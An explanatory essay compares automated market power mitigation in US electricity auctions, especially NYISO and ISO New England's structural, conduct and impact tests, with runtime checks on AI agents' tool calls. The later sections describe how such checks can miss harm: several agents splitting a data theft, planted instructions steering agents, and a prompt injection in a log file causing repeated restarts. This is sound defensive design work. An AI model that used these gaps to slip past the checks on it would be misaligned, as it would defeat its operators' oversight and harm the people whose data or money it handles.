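# Automated runtime checks on AI agent actions, modeled on market power mitigation in US electricity markets

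## How grid operators check bids, and what the comparison with AI agents involves

Market power mitigation is the screening of power plants' bids in US electricity auctions. A grid operator is the non-profit body that runs a region's transmission grid and electricity auctions. Every plant offering to sell electricity sends the operator a bid, which states a price for a given quantity. If a plant could push up the market price, the operator's software compares its bid with an estimate of what that plant would bid under competition. If the bid is far above the estimate and would raise the market price, the software replaces the bid with the estimate before anyone pays. The New York grid operator (NYISO) wrote its first such rules in 1999 and automated them in 2001.

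Operators of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to take actions as well as write text, face a similar task. They have to decide, often within seconds and without knowing the motive, whether an unusual action is abuse, a mistake or a sensible response to unusual circumstances. Grid operators have let software make such decisions for more than two decades, and much of the record is public.

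### One price for every seller

Each seller tells the grid operator how much electricity it can produce and the price it will accept. According to ISO New England's *Who decides where New England’s electricity comes from?* (2026), software then sorts the bids from cheapest to most expensive and accepts them in that order until supply meets demand. The last accepted bid sets the clearing price, and every seller with an accepted bid receives that price, even if it bid less.

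Suppose three plants serve a town, and each can produce 100 megawatts (MW). A plant's marginal cost is the cost of producing one more megawatt-hour (MWh). At a gas or oil plant, that cost is mostly fuel. The marginal cost is $20 at plant A, $30 at plant B and $35 at plant C.

| Hour | Demand | A runs at | B runs at | C runs at | Clearing price per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hour, all bid at cost | 150 MW | 100 MW | 50 MW | 0 MW | $30 |
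| Busy hour, all bid at cost | 250 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW | 50 MW | $35 |
| Busy hour, C bids $500 | 250 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW | 50 MW | $500 |

In the ordinary hour A makes $10 on each MWh, or $1,000 in all, and B just covers its marginal cost. Plants that cost less to run than the marginal plant keep the difference, as Penn State's *Uniform Price Auction* explains. A gains nothing by raising its bid from $20 to $25, because B sets the price either way. If A bids more than $35, B and C supply the whole town and A sells nothing. B can raise its bid to as much as $35 before C takes its place. In a market with hundreds of plants, the gap to the next bid is usually smaller, so a seller facing real competition does best to bid near its marginal cost.

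The single clearing price rule has critics. Justice Elena Kagan of the US Supreme Court illustrated the rule with four plants that ask for $10, $20, $30 and $40. The operator needs the cheapest three, and all three receive $30. *Why We Should Not Be Quick to Move Away from Single Clearing Price Auctions* quotes her example and then an objection from Mark Christie, a former member of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves the operators' market rules. Christie questioned why a cheap plant should receive a price well above its own bid. One answer is that if each plant received only what it asked for, the $20 plant would stop bidding $20 and try to guess the $30 plant's price. With a single clearing price, a competitive seller has little reason to guess, so its bid stays close to a figure that an outsider can estimate from fuel prices and the plant's efficiency. Grid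 operators need that estimate as a normal level to check bids against.

Real markets are larger and more complicated than the town. ISO New England's *How Resources Are Selected and Prices Are Set* reports that the New England grid has 900 points, each with its own price, partly because full transmission lines can keep cheap power from reaching some places. A plant with dozens of rivals across the region may have only one or two that can deliver power to a given city on a hot afternoon.

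### Withholding and shortage

Market power is a seller's ability to raise the price profitably above the competitive level. In the busy hour the town needs 250 MW, and any two of its plants can produce only 200. Each plant is therefore a pivotal supplier, meaning the operator cannot meet demand without it. If C asks for $500 per MWh, the operator has to accept, and the town's bill for the hour rises from $8,750 to $125,000. C still sells only 50 MW, so most of the extra money goes to A and B, which did not change their bids.

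ISO New England's *2025 State of the Market Report*, by the region's external market monitor, classes C's behavior as economic withholding, in which a seller asks for more than a competitive price and so cuts its output or otherwise raises the clearing price. In physical withholding, a seller keeps usable capacity out of the auction, for example by understating what a plant can produce. Suppose one company owns both A and B and falsely declares B out of order in the ordinary hour. C supplies the missing power, the clearing price rises from $30 to $35, and A's margin grows from $1,000 to $1,500. The company loses no profit on B, which was only covering its cost. According to the monitor, withholding is profitable only when a seller gains more on what it still sells than it loses on what it holds back. If the company had already sold A's output under a fixed-price contract, the higher price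 would not help it.

Prices also rise when nobody withholds power. On a very hot day, the town might want 320 MW at ordinary prices. The three plants can produce only 300 MW, so the price has to rise until buyers cut back by 20 MW. If that happens at $500, households see the same price as when C exploited its position, but this time it reflects a real shortage, and a competitive market needs such hours. The Cato Institute's *Mismeasuring Electricity Market Power* points out that nobody would build even the most expensive plant without expecting prices to cover its fixed capital costs as well as its running costs. If the price never went above $35, C would never recover any of its construction cost.

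The two $500 hours differ in idle capacity. When C exploits its position, it leaves idle 50 MW that could run at a cost of $35 and sell for $500, while in the shortage no capacity is idle. New England's monitor looks for withholding after the event in much the same way. It calculates an "output gap", which is the capacity that would have been clearly profitable to run at the clearing price, minus what the plant actually produced. The gap is 50 MW for C in the busy hour and zero in the shortage. The two cases are harder to tell apart at the time of bidding, because a seller that expects a shortage may also bid well above its cost.

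### The sequence of tests

*Strategic bid response under automated market power mitigation in electricity markets* (Fusar Bassini, Adelowo and colleagues, 2025) describes the sequence of tests that New York and New England use to tell such bids apart. A structural test checks whether conditions give the seller market power, for instance because it is pivotal or because full transmission lines have cut an area off. If they do, a conduct test compares the bid with the plant's reference level, which is the operator's estimate of what that plant would bid under competition. The bid passes unless it exceeds the reference level by more than a set tolerance. If it fails, an impact test recalculates the auction with the reference level in place of the bid to see whether the clearing price would change by more than a set amount. If it would, the operator mitigates the bid by replacing it with the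 reference level. In the busy hour, C is pivotal, its $500 bid is far above its reference level of about $35, and the recalculated price is $35, so the software replaces the bid with $35. C still runs and is paid the clearing price, like everyone else. Six US operators use some version of automated mitigation. Some mitigate on structural conditions alone, and ISO New England skips the impact test for several kinds of bid that normally affect only side payments to the plant.

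### New York's move from next-day checks to automated ones

In November 1999 FERC let New York's grid operator, NYISO, question sellers and send letters demanding that they stop, but refused to let it replace their bids. FERC's *Order Approving Extension of Automatic Mitigation Procedures Subject to Conditions* (2001) recounts that NYISO had proposed no specific thresholds, and that replacing bids without them would have given it too much discretion over prices. In March 2000 FERC accepted a set of numerical thresholds and rejected NYISO's request to keep them confidential. The thresholds limited the staff's discretion and were also precise enough for a program to apply, though automation came a year later.

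FERC required that mitigation affect only future prices, never prices buyers had already paid. New York's day-ahead auction sets prices for each hour of the following day, and NYISO could tell that a bid had failed the tests only after the day's calculation had finished, when there was no time to run it again. Staff asked the seller for an explanation. If the answer did not satisfy them, they cut the seller's bids in the next day's auction, provided the conduct continued and they expected similar conditions. A seller with market power could therefore count on at least one day at the inflated price. NYISO's *Exigent Circumstances Filing of the New York Independent System Operator, Inc* (2001), its request to FERC for permission to automate, called this "an invitation to exercise market power".

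NYISO supported the request with the example of June 26, 2000, when by its account buyers paid over $100 million extra before it could act. Later in 2001, the power company Dynegy told FERC that NYISO had dropped the example and now blamed the price spike on "seams problems", meaning friction at the borders between neighboring grids. New York's state utility regulator continued to cite the figure. The one-day gap was a better argument for automation because it existed regardless of what happened on June 26.

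The design came out of a series of meetings with market participants about what they called a "circuit breaker". *Automated Mitigation Procedures* (Golemboski, Hargrave and de Mello, 2001) describes the steps. NYISO's day-ahead software first calculates prices from the bids as sellers submitted them. If no zone's price exceeds $150/MWh, the check ends. If one does, the software replaces the bids in the affected area that failed the conduct test with their reference levels for the high-priced hours, then recalculates prices. If this lowers prices by more than the impact threshold, the reference levels stay in for the rest of the calculation. Otherwise, the software restores the original bids. NYISO said the $150 starting point saved time, because a bid was very unlikely to fail the tests below that price and the extra calculation could delay the posting of prices.

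NYISO left hydroelectric plants and sellers outside the state out of the automated check, because their main cost is the value of selling at another time or place. A dam that releases water now can't use it to generate power in a more expensive hour tomorrow, and the value of waiting can change too quickly for a reference level, the estimate of a seller's normal bid, to follow. NYISO also left out companies with 50 MW or less, which can rarely move the price. All these sellers remained subject to the slower manual procedure.

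FERC's *Order on Requests for Rehearing and Motion* (2003) says the program "simply eliminates the 24 hour lag" of the manual checks. The tests and thresholds were the same, but *Edison Mission Energy, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2005), a federal appeals court decision reprinted by FindLaw, lists four important differences. The automated check ran only when prices would exceed $150, replaced bids immediately, tested suspect bids together, and left it to the seller to ask for a consultation.

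Testing sellers jointly can catch price increases that individual tests miss. Suppose B and C both bid $500 in the busy hour. If the operator replaces only one of these bids, it still needs 50 MW from the other seller at $500, so the price doesn't change. A check that tests sellers one at a time therefore passes both bids. Replacing both together lowers the price to $35. However, under joint testing a seller can lose its bid over a price increase it could not have caused alone. Sellers asked FERC for individual review, but FERC accepted NYISO's reply that this was impractical within the automated program.

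The manual rules required NYISO to ask a seller for an explanation before cutting its bid, but under the automated rules a seller with a good reason for its bid had to come forward first or complain after the bid was cut. NYISO did not consider this onerous, because it told each seller its own reference levels, the thresholds were public, and owners knew their plants' costs best. FERC added that a seller who bid early enough could still explain its bid in advance. The court expected most consultation to follow mitigation. At that point NYISO could compensate a seller whose bid it had wrongly cut, but it would not raise the clearing price paid to other sellers.

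FERC shared some of these doubts. In June 2001 it approved the procedure only until October 31, because the procedure might hold down prices when market power was not the cause, Oil & Gas Journal's *FERC approves New York ISO price control plan* (2001) reported. By NYISO's count, prices reached $150 twelve times that summer and the software capped bids four times, which saved buyers more than $11 million. At least one of those caps was an error. FERC's *Order Modifying and Accepting Compliance Filing* (2005) confirms that the procedure incorrectly cut the most expensive part of a Dynegy bid for August 10, 2001. According to Dynegy, NYISO maintained that the program had worked as designed and blamed data from earlier in the process. FERC extended the procedure in November 2001 and approved it without an end date in 2002, but the appeals court vacated the 2002 approval in 2005.

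### Agents, tool calls and runtime checks

*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) notes that large language models have quickly moved from producing text to taking actions. An AI agent is a language model in a program that lets it act, look at the result and act again until it finishes a task. It acts through tools, which are functions that other software provides. In *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026), which tests agents on studies of the power grid, the tools include routines for calculating power flows and screening for equipment failures. Other agents' tools may search a mailbox, edit a file or move money.

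A tool call is a single action by which an agent affects the world, such as running a command, sending a message or making a payment. For example, an agent that pays a company's monthly invoices reads each invoice, looks up the supplier in the accounts, and sends the bank's software a request with a payee and an amount. The model only writes the request, as a line of text in a fixed format, and another program receives it and makes the payment.

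A runtime check is software that inspects a tool call before it takes effect, then allows, holds, changes or blocks it. If the agent asks to pay $40,000 to an account that the company has never used, a check might hold the payment until an employee confirms it. *PowerAgentBench-SS* has a simple version of this in its human-supervised mode, where selected actions can require approval and the system records the decision.

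Most automatic testing of agents happens later than that. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* describes several well-known examples, including SWE-bench, which runs a software project's own tests on code that an agent has changed, and τ-bench, which compares the final state of a database with the state that a correct agent would have left. Both measure what an action did, which is a sounder basis for judgment than the agent's description of it, but they do so after the action is over, in an environment where mistakes do no harm. A runtime check has to produce a result while the payment is still pending. NYISO made a similar change in timing in 2001, when it moved its tests from the day after the auction into the auction itself.

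### Matching the parts

A brief search found no published proposal to check AI agents' actions the way grid operators check electricity bids. The pairings below are therefore an argument by analogy, and the electricity sources support only the claims about electricity markets.

| Electricity market | AI agent | Strength of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | Agent acting for a user or a company | Weak. A seller wants profit; an agent's harmful call may come from a mistake or from instructions that an outsider has planted in a document. |
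| Bid | Tool call | Fair. Both are formal requests that software receives before they take effect, but a bid is a price and a quantity, and a tool call can be almost anything. |
| Clearing price | The files, accounts and people that a call affects | Weak. No single number describes them. |
| Market power | Access and permissions that make serious harm possible | Fair. Both depend on the situation as well as on the actor. |
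| Scarcity | Circumstances that justify an unusual action, such as shutting down a server during a break-in | Good. |
| Structural test | Test of whether this agent could do serious harm here | Good. |
| Reference level | Reference behavior: an estimate of what a well-behaved agent would do in the same task | Weak. Fuel prices and efficiency narrow down a plant's cost, while one task may have many acceptable solutions. |
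| Conduct test | Test of how far a call departs from reference behavior | Fair for amounts of money or data, weak for most other calls. |
| Impact test | Comparison of the outcome with and without the suspect call | Weak outside closed systems. A grid operator can rerun the software that sets the price; nobody can rerun a customer's reaction to an email. |
| Mitigation | Replacement of the call with a safer one | Weak. A plant with a lower bid still supplies the same electricity, but a changed call may wreck the rest of the agent's plan. |
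| Consultation with the seller | Question to the user, or human approval | Good. |
| Grid operator, under FERC's oversight | Company that runs the runtime check | Weak. The company may also be the one that built or sells the agent. |

Several of the weak matches arise because agent actions, such as deleting a folder, have no common unit for measuring both how unusual they are and how much harm they do. Every bid in an auction affects the price per MWh, so the operator can use that unit to measure both a bid's departure from normal and the damage it does. Among agent actions, payments come closest, because an amount can be compared with past amounts and a loss is also measured in money. A check on an agent's payments could therefore borrow more of the market design than a check on its emails or code.

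New York's joint testing, however, fits agents fairly well. An agent might read a customer database, compress a file and upload it to an outside server. Each call is ordinary office work, so a check that examines them one at a time may pass all three, even though together they can amount to data theft. This is much as a test of each seller separately passes both $500 bids in the busy hour. The comparison is not exact, because B's and C's bids reach the operator at the same time, while the agent's calls arrive one after another, so the agent has already read the database by the time the upload reveals the pattern.

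The last row of the table concerns who runs the check. *Simulating Arbitrage Optimization for Market Monitoring in Gas and Electricity Transmission Networks* (2026) names accessible, comprehensive data and institutional independence as requirements for effective market monitoring. A company that screens its own agents has the data but lacks the independence, and its own business suffers whenever its check delays a legitimate call.

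## The structural test: deciding when a check is needed

Most of the time, a seller that bids too high loses the sale to a competitor, so the grid operator doesn't need to check its bid. The structural test identifies the exceptions. It depends on market conditions, such as how much each company can produce and which lines are full, so a seller can fail it even if it bids at cost and has no plan to bid higher. In New York and New England, failing carries no penalty and only leads to the conduct test.

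### The residual supply index

The residual supply index (RSI) measures how well the market could manage without a particular company. In their study of bids in New England, Fusar Bassini and colleagues calculate it for each company and hour:

RSI = (total supply − the company's supply) ÷ (load + reserves)

Load is the demand at that moment, and reserves are the spare capacity the operator keeps ready in case a plant or line fails. If the index is below 1, the other companies cannot cover load and reserves, and the company is a pivotal supplier.

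Suppose the operator wants 30 MW of reserves in the town with three 100 MW plants, each with its own owner. In the ordinary hour, when demand is 150 MW, plant C's index is (300 − 100) ÷ (150 + 30), or 1.11, so the town can do without C. In the busy hour, when demand is 250 MW, the index is 200 ÷ 280, or 0.71, so C is pivotal.

ISO New England's market rules reach the same result by subtraction. The software subtracts load and reserves from total supply to get the supply margin, and a company is pivotal if its offers total more than that margin. In the busy hour the margin is 20 MW and C offers 100 MW, so C is pivotal. The software repeats this test before each new operating plan and each round of instructions to the plants. It counts all of a company's offers together. If one company owned both A and B, its index in the ordinary hour would be 100 ÷ 180, or 0.56, so the company would be pivotal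 even though neither plant would be pivotal alone.

Size alone is a poor guide to market power. US antitrust agencies measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of all companies' market shares, and typically treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The External Market Monitor's *2025 Assessment of the ISO New England Electricity Markets* (2026) reports a higher index for Connecticut (959) than for New England as a whole (407), but Connecticut had a pivotal supplier in almost no hours of 2025, while New England had one in 16% of hours. The index leaves out demand, so it doesn't show how much spare supply a company's competitors have when it is needed.

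A pivotal supplier does not always have market power. The external monitor points out that the supplier must also foresee that it will be pivotal and have something to gain from a higher price. The structural test covers only the ability to raise prices, so it flags some sellers that would gain nothing from doing so.

### What triggers a closer look

Grid operators use different conditions to decide which bids go on to the conduct test.

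| Grid operator | Trigger |
|---|---|
| New England (ISO-NE) | One company is pivotal, or full lines have cut the plant's area off from cheaper power |
| New York (NYISO) | Lines serving the plant's location are congested |
| PJM (mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest) | Three companies are jointly pivotal |
| California (CAISO) | A line is full, and the companies that could relieve it face too little competition |

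New England applies its pivotal supplier test only in the real-time market, which sets prices every few minutes during the day. In the day-ahead auction, it uses the test for cut-off areas instead. A plant is considered to be in a cut-off area if its local price is more than $25/MWh above the price at the Hub, the region's central reference point. The conduct test's strictness depends on which of these tests triggered it. A pivotal company's bid may exceed its reference level by at most $100/MWh, but in a cut-off area, where a plant may have very few competitors, the limit is at most $25/MWh.

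New York's trigger is very sensitive. According to Fusar Bassini and colleagues, screening starts once congestion adds $0.04/MWh to the cost of power at a plant's location, and New York City always counts as congested. *Redesigning Automated Market Power Mitigation in Electricity Markets* (Adelowo and Bohland, 2022), which compares rules from 2019 and 2020, instead lists New York's procedure as not tied to transmission constraints and as including a partial test for pivotal suppliers. Both accounts may be right about different parts of the rules, since Fusar Bassini and colleagues studied only one type of New York mitigation. Adelowo and Bohland report that California's 2019 rules required both a transmission constraint and a pivotal supplier test that used the RSI.

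PJM's three-supplier test checks whether companies could raise prices together, even without an agreement. Suppose five companies can each deliver 40 MW to a cut-off area that needs 110 MW. Without any one of them, 160 MW remains and the index is 1.45. Without two it is 1.09, and without three it is 0.73. A test of single companies would pass all five, but any three could set the price if they all bid high. PJM tests each company together with the two largest others, so it needs only one calculation per company.

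### How often the test fires

In 2025, New England had at least one pivotal supplier in 32.6% of the real-time market's five-minute intervals, but in only 4.1% of day-ahead hours (ISO New England's internal market monitor, *2025 Annual Markets Report*, 2026). The gap exists mainly because more plants can compete a day in advance. A plant that takes many hours to start can still be ready for tomorrow afternoon, but if it is off when the afternoon comes, it can't start in time, so the real-time test leaves it out. The real-time market also has to handle unexpected events, such as the sudden failure of a plant.

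Suppose the town has a fourth 100 MW plant, D, that needs twelve hours to start. The day before the busy hour, C's index is (400 − 100) ÷ 280, or 1.07, so C is not pivotal. The cheaper plants can cover the expected demand and reserves, so the auction leaves D off. The next day, C's index is 0.71 because D can't start in time.

The external monitor's figure of 16% covers the same real-time market in the same year. It differs partly because the monitor assumes owners will not withhold nuclear output, which is inflexible and costly to hold back. The monitor also makes different assumptions about which supply is available and runs the test at a different frequency.

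Such choices can change the result because New England operates close to the cutoff. By ISO New England's figures, the average real-time index for the largest supplier was 1.04 in 2025, meaning that the other companies could on average cover the need with only 4% to spare. The index averaged 1.06 in 2021, only slightly higher, yet the share of intervals with a pivotal supplier rose by almost 15 percentage points between the two years, from 18.0% in 2021. The internal monitor attributes the change mainly to falling imports, which have left the region more dependent on its own plants.

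Far fewer than a third of bids go on to the conduct test, because the trigger covers only the pivotal company's plants. The monitor counts in asset-hours, or one generator running for one hour. Of the 1.9 million asset-hours subject to mitigation in 2025, about 132,000, or 7%, failed at least one structural test, and the software replaced bids in 399. Six companies accounted for three quarters of the structural failures.

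### What the New England test misses

New England's internal monitor has asked for several changes to the structural tests. None is in the operator's current work plan, although two of the requests date from 2015.

The pivotal supplier test can give the wrong result if it ignores common ownership. If A and B belong to two subsidiaries of one parent, testing each subsidiary separately gives an index of 1.11 in the ordinary hour, while the correct figure for the parent is 0.56. The monitor wants the test to account for affiliations between market participants and the operator to keep a database of who controls what. The monitor considers this more urgent now that mergers are concentrating ownership.

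The test also takes too little account of how fast plants can increase their output (ramping). Suppose B is running at 50 MW in the ordinary hour and can add only 20 MW before the next interval. If the test counts B's full 100 MW, C's index is 1.11. If it counts only the 70 MW that B can deliver in time, C's index is 170 ÷ 180, or 0.94, and C is pivotal.

Finally, the local test covers only areas that cannot import enough power, not export-constrained areas, where plants can produce more than the lines can carry away. Sellers there may also have few competitors, and the monitor has seen wind and solar plants bid above their costs and go unused as a result. The amounts are small so far. New England left 117 gigawatt-hours of renewable output unused in 2025, less than 0.1% of its supply, and high bids caused only about 13% of such losses over the past five years.

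Fusar Bassini and colleagues point out another possible blind spot: small companies rarely face the conduct test, even though the largest companies do not necessarily bid the highest prices. The blind spot matters most when the region needs several small companies at once, as in the example of the five 40 MW sellers, because they would all pass a test that checks one company at a time.

### Gates for AI agents

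By analogy, a structural test could screen an AI agent's tool calls for those that need a close check. The test would be based on what the agent could do, not what it seems to intend, because intent is hard to judge from outside. It is much easier to establish whether the agent can make a particular payment.

The simplest gate is a list of the agent's credentials, the passwords and keys that let it into other systems. An agent that can pay invoices would face a close check, but one that can only read them would not. Credentials are easy to look up, but they have the same weakness as market share because they describe the agent and not the situation. An agent with payment rights would face a close check on every $12 charge, while one without them would pass even though it could email the accounts department and ask an employee to pay.

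A gate could depend instead on whether anyone can undo the call. Moving a file to a recycle bin would pass, but deleting the only copy would go to the close check. Whether a call can be undone can change from day to day, for instance if last night's backup failed, so the software would have to look it up each time. Nobody can take back an email once the recipient has read it, so this gate, used alone, would send every outgoing message to the close check, including thousands of harmless ones.

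Another candidate is the amount of money or data the agent can reach. The gate should count everything the agent could move, just as New England's test adds up all of a company's plants. An agent that may pay up to $500 at a time without approval, and can make 200 payments an hour, can move $100,000 an hour.

The closest counterpart to a pivotal supplier is an agent whose mistake nothing else would stop. If the company's bank holds every payment to a new payee for a day while an employee reviews it, a runtime check can let such a payment through. But if the payee is already on the approved list, the bank pays at once and the runtime check is the last safeguard. The gap between the day-ahead and real-time figures suggests counting only safeguards that can act in time. A monthly audit wouldn't count because it can't stop tonight's payment, just as plant D can't help meet this afternoon's demand.

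The gates would probably work better together. One possible rule is to check a call closely if the possible loss is large, nobody could reverse it, and no other safeguard would act in time. Under this rule, the invoice agent could read documents and pay small regular bills without a close check. A change to a supplier's bank details would trigger the check even though no money moves, because if the new details were wrong, every later payment to that supplier would look normal but go to the wrong account.

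This rule could still fail in the ways New England's tests do. Ten agents with separate names may all follow instructions from one person, much as two subsidiaries may belong to one parent. An employee with 400 approvals waiting is nominally a safeguard but, like a plant that ramps slowly, may not act soon enough. A gate designed to catch money leaving the company could miss an agent that corrupts the company's records.

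### When several agents need checking together

Several agents can also split the steps of a data theft among them. Suppose one can read the customer database, a second can copy files into a shared folder, and a third can publish that folder on the web. A joint test would pool their permissions and show that they can leak the database together, although none of them can do it alone. The test would not require evidence that the agents are cooperating, just as PJM does not require evidence of a cartel. A single planted document could steer all three agents if they each read it.

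Testing every combination of agents is difficult because there are so many. A company with 50 agents has 19,600 possible groups of three. PJM avoids this problem by testing each electricity supplier with the two largest others, which works because one supplier's megawatts can replace another's. Permissions aren't interchangeable in this way, so the agent that completes a leak may be the one with the fewest permissions, such as a scheduling assistant that can publish a web page.

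It may be easier to start from the harm. The company could list the outcomes it most wants to prevent, work out which permissions each one requires, and look for groups of agents that together hold those permissions and can pass information to each other. Calls that supply a missing step toward one of those outcomes would then go to the close check. This method covers only harms that someone has thought of. Larger groups also create more false alarms, as they do in the market. If PJM tested four of the five 40 MW sellers together, the group would be pivotal whenever the area needed more than 40 MW.

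### Checking everything or using a gate

The main argument for checking every call is that a gate's mistakes are hard to notice. If the gate wrongly passes a call, nobody looks at it again, and New England's experience suggests that known gaps can go unfixed for a decade. The region's internal market monitor wants to remove the pivotal supplier test from the capacity market, which pays plants to be available in a future period. ISO New England's report recommends considering the price impact of the offers under review, whether or not they come from a pivotal supplier. The monitor expects this to reduce both over-mitigation and under-mitigation.

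The argument for a gate is that harmful calls are rare, so even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of an agent's million calls are harmful, and the close check wrongly stops 1% of the harmless calls it examines. Checking every call would stop about 10,000 harmless ones. If a gate sends only 7% of calls to the check, that number falls to about 700. But suppose the gate also lets 10 of the harmful calls skip the check. The gate is then worth using only if those 10 calls do less damage than interrupting another 9,300 harmless calls would.

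New England's day-ahead market for reserves, which opened in March 2025, offers partial evidence of what happens without a structural test. Its mitigation relies on conduct and impact tests, and the External Market Monitor for ISO-NE lists no structural test among its steps. In the market's early months, the software cut bids far more often than in the energy market, often when demand was low or moderate. The cuts disproportionately affected smaller sellers that were unlikely to have market power. The monitor named very tight thresholds as a primary reason, and in July 2026 ISO New England (2026) asked FERC to approve a higher minimum for the impact threshold. The lack of a structural test may therefore not be the cause, although such a test would probably have spared many of the small sellers.

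New England's energy market combines the two approaches. ISO New England, the grid operator, checks the start-up fee of every plant it schedules, with no structural test, but a fee fails only if it is more than three times its reference level. When the operator orders a plant to run outside the normal price order, competitors cannot undercut it, so a bid can fail if it is more than 10% above its reference level.

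An agent's calls could go through a similar arrangement. A quick, tolerant check would cover every call and stop only those far outside the normal range, such as a payment 50 times the usual amount. If the gate flagged a call, a slower, stricter check would follow, such as an employee's approval. A call that the gate wrongly passed would still face the tolerant check.

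## The conduct test: how much departure from normal is tolerated

A seller that fails the structural test may still bid above its plant's reference level, up to a limit set by the conduct test. In New England, a pivotal company's bid fails if it exceeds the reference level by more than $100/MWh or 300%, whichever is lower, according to ISO New England's *Market Monitoring, Reporting and Market Power Mitigation* (2025).

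A plant can bid above its reference level by 300% or $100, whichever is lower. For a plant with a reference level of $40, 300% would be $120, so the $100 applies and the limit is $140. When the reference level is below $33.33, the percentage is lower, so a plant with a reference level of $20 can bid up to $80. Bids under $25 always pass. Without that exemption, a plant with a reference level of $2 would fail for bidding $9.

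The $100 ceiling makes the rule proportionally stricter when fuel is expensive. A seller can ask for up to three and a half times a reference level of $40, but only one and a half times a reference level of $200.

### Tighter and looser limits

Both New England and New York vary the limit with the situation. For a plant with a reference level of $40, the highest bids that pass are:

| Situation | Tolerance above the reference level | Highest passing bid |
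|---|---|---|
| New England, pivotal company | $100 or 300%, whichever is lower | $140 |
| New England, cut-off area | $25 or 50%, whichever is lower | $60 |
| New England, plant that the operator dispatches manually | 10% | $44 |
| New York, area with 187 congested hours in the past year | Formula (below) | $75.58 |
| New York, plant that the operator calls on for reliability | $10 or 10%, whichever is higher | $50 |

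The limits are tightest where competition is weakest, such as when ISO New England manually dispatches a plant to fix a short-term problem on the grid. ISO New England checks start-up fees at every plant it schedules, but the limit is much looser, at 200% above the reference level. A plant with a reference start-up fee of $5,000 can ask for up to $15,000.

The two limits also catch different things. In 2025, New England's operator manually dispatched plants for 1,106 asset-hours and cut bids in 210 of them, more than half of the year's total of 399. The test for start-up and similar fees affected three companies and 68 asset-hours. ISO New England's internal market monitor says this test is meant to catch grossly overstated costs. It suspects that some sellers fail the test because they don't update their bids when gas prices move, so a very loose limit may mostly catch mistakes.

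### New York's shrinking tolerance

For congested areas, New York calculates the tolerance from the past year's prices and congestion. Fusar Bassini and colleagues give the formula:

tolerance = (2% × average price × 8,760) ÷ constrained hours

In 2018 the Capital area, around Albany, had an average price of $37.98/MWh and 187 constrained hours, meaning hours in which full transmission lines limited supply to the area. A year has 8,760 hours, so the tolerance was 0.02 × 37.98 × 8,760 ÷ 187, or $35.58/MWh.

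The formula in effect lets a seller raise the average price over a year by 2%. If a seller raised the price by $35.58 in all 187 constrained hours, the yearly average would rise by $0.76, which is 2% of $37.98. The tolerance falls as the number of constrained hours rises, to $6.65 with 1,000 hours and $1.66 with 4,000. This is because a markup that costs buyers little over a year when it is occasional would cost them a great deal if it applied in half of all hours.

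At the other extreme, the formula would allow very large markups in areas that are rarely congested. NYISO's *Criteria for Imposing Mitigation Measures* therefore caps the real-time tolerance at the general limit, which is the same as New England's. At the Capital area's prices, the $100 cap would apply when there are fewer than about 67 constrained hours. The formula is also based on past congestion. If a major line fails in an area that was rarely congested last year, sellers there start with a generous tolerance just as their market power increases. NYISO can adjust the number of hours after a significant change in conditions.

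### Why a failing bid loses the whole tolerance

The conduct test tolerates bids somewhat above the reference level, even though that level is the operator's best estimate of a competitive bid. Fusar Bassini and colleagues trace this tolerance to the idea of workable competition, which accepts that sellers in real markets will charge moderate markups. The tolerance also gives sellers some room to recover fixed costs and protects them if the estimate is too low. Its size is largely a matter of judgment, since nobody has calibrated the thresholds against market data.

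A bid that fails the conduct test, and the impact test where one applies, drops past the limit to the reference level. Fusar Bassini and colleagues call this a price cap with a penalty.

In the busy hour in the three-plant town, plant C is pivotal and has a reference level of $35, so its limit is $135. If C bids $135, the bid passes and sets the clearing price. The town pays $33,750 for the hour instead of $8,750, and C earns $5,000 above its running costs. If C bids $136, the software replaces the bid with $35, the price falls to $35, and C earns nothing above its running costs. If the software lowered failing bids only to the limit, C could bid $500 every time and still get $135.

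The penalty can extend to parts of the bid that did not fail. In New England, a bid can have up to ten steps, each with its own price for a further amount of output. If one step of a pivotal company's bid fails both tests, the software resets all the steps, the plant's start-up fee and its hourly fee for staying on to their reference levels, except where the seller's own figure is lower. In the real-time market, the reset lasts until the company has gone a full hour without being pivotal. New York's rule for reliability plants replaces only the parts of the bid that exceeded their limits.

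This design gives sellers a reason to keep their offers well within the limit, especially since they can't be sure when they are pivotal. It doesn't prevent markups within the limit, and it could force a seller whose reference level is too low to run at a loss, such as a plant with a true cost of $150 and an outdated reference level of $40.

### Measuring a tool call

No single number describes a tool call, but a company could count some of its effects and set a limit on each count.

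| Quantity | What a limit could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Paying an invoice five times | Paying the right amount to the wrong account |
| Records touched | Copying the whole customer database | Copying one very sensitive contract |
| Permissions used | A scheduling agent that starts making payments | Misuse of a permission that the task requires |
| Calls per task | Restarting a server 50 times | One command that deletes everything |

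Besides prices, sellers state how long a plant takes to start, how long it must then run and the least it can produce. A seller could keep a plant out of the market by overstating any of these. ISO New England allows a stated time to exceed its reference value by up to two hours and requires a minimum output to stay below twice its reference value. It also limits the total excess across the four time figures to six hours, so a seller that adds two hours to each passes the individual limits but fails the combined one.

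New England also tests some costs as a combined figure. For the cost of bringing a plant into service, the software adds the start-up fee, the hourly fees and the cost of the plant's minimum output. Suppose the start-up fee should be $2,000 and the other costs $2,500 an hour, for a reference total of $12,000 over four hours. If the seller triples the start-up fee, the total rises to $16,000, which is 33% too high and fails the 25% limit for cut-off areas. If the plant runs for twelve hours, the start-up fee is a smaller share of the total, so tripling it raises the total from $32,000 to $36,000, or 12.5%, and the offer passes.

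A single risk score for an agent would have the same weakness, made worse because its parts have no common unit. Suppose a company scores its invoice agent by averaging two ratios, spending compared with normal and records read compared with normal, and stops the agent if the average exceeds 2. An agent that spends nothing and reads three and a half times the usual number of records scores 1.75 and passes, because the zero for spending lowers the average. Separate limits of 2 would stop it, although they would pass an agent that reached 1.9 on both ratios. New England's treatment of the time figures suggests using both combined and separate limits where the quantities share a unit, and only separate limits where they don't.

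### RATION, a conduct test for agents

Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, describe a runtime check that comes close to a conduct test, although it comes from computer access control rather than electricity markets. It is mainly a defense against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, file or message that the agent reads. They argue for counting actions because harm can build up from permitted ones. For example, a line planted in a log file might lead an agent to restart a service repeatedly. Each restart is permitted, but the service never becomes available.

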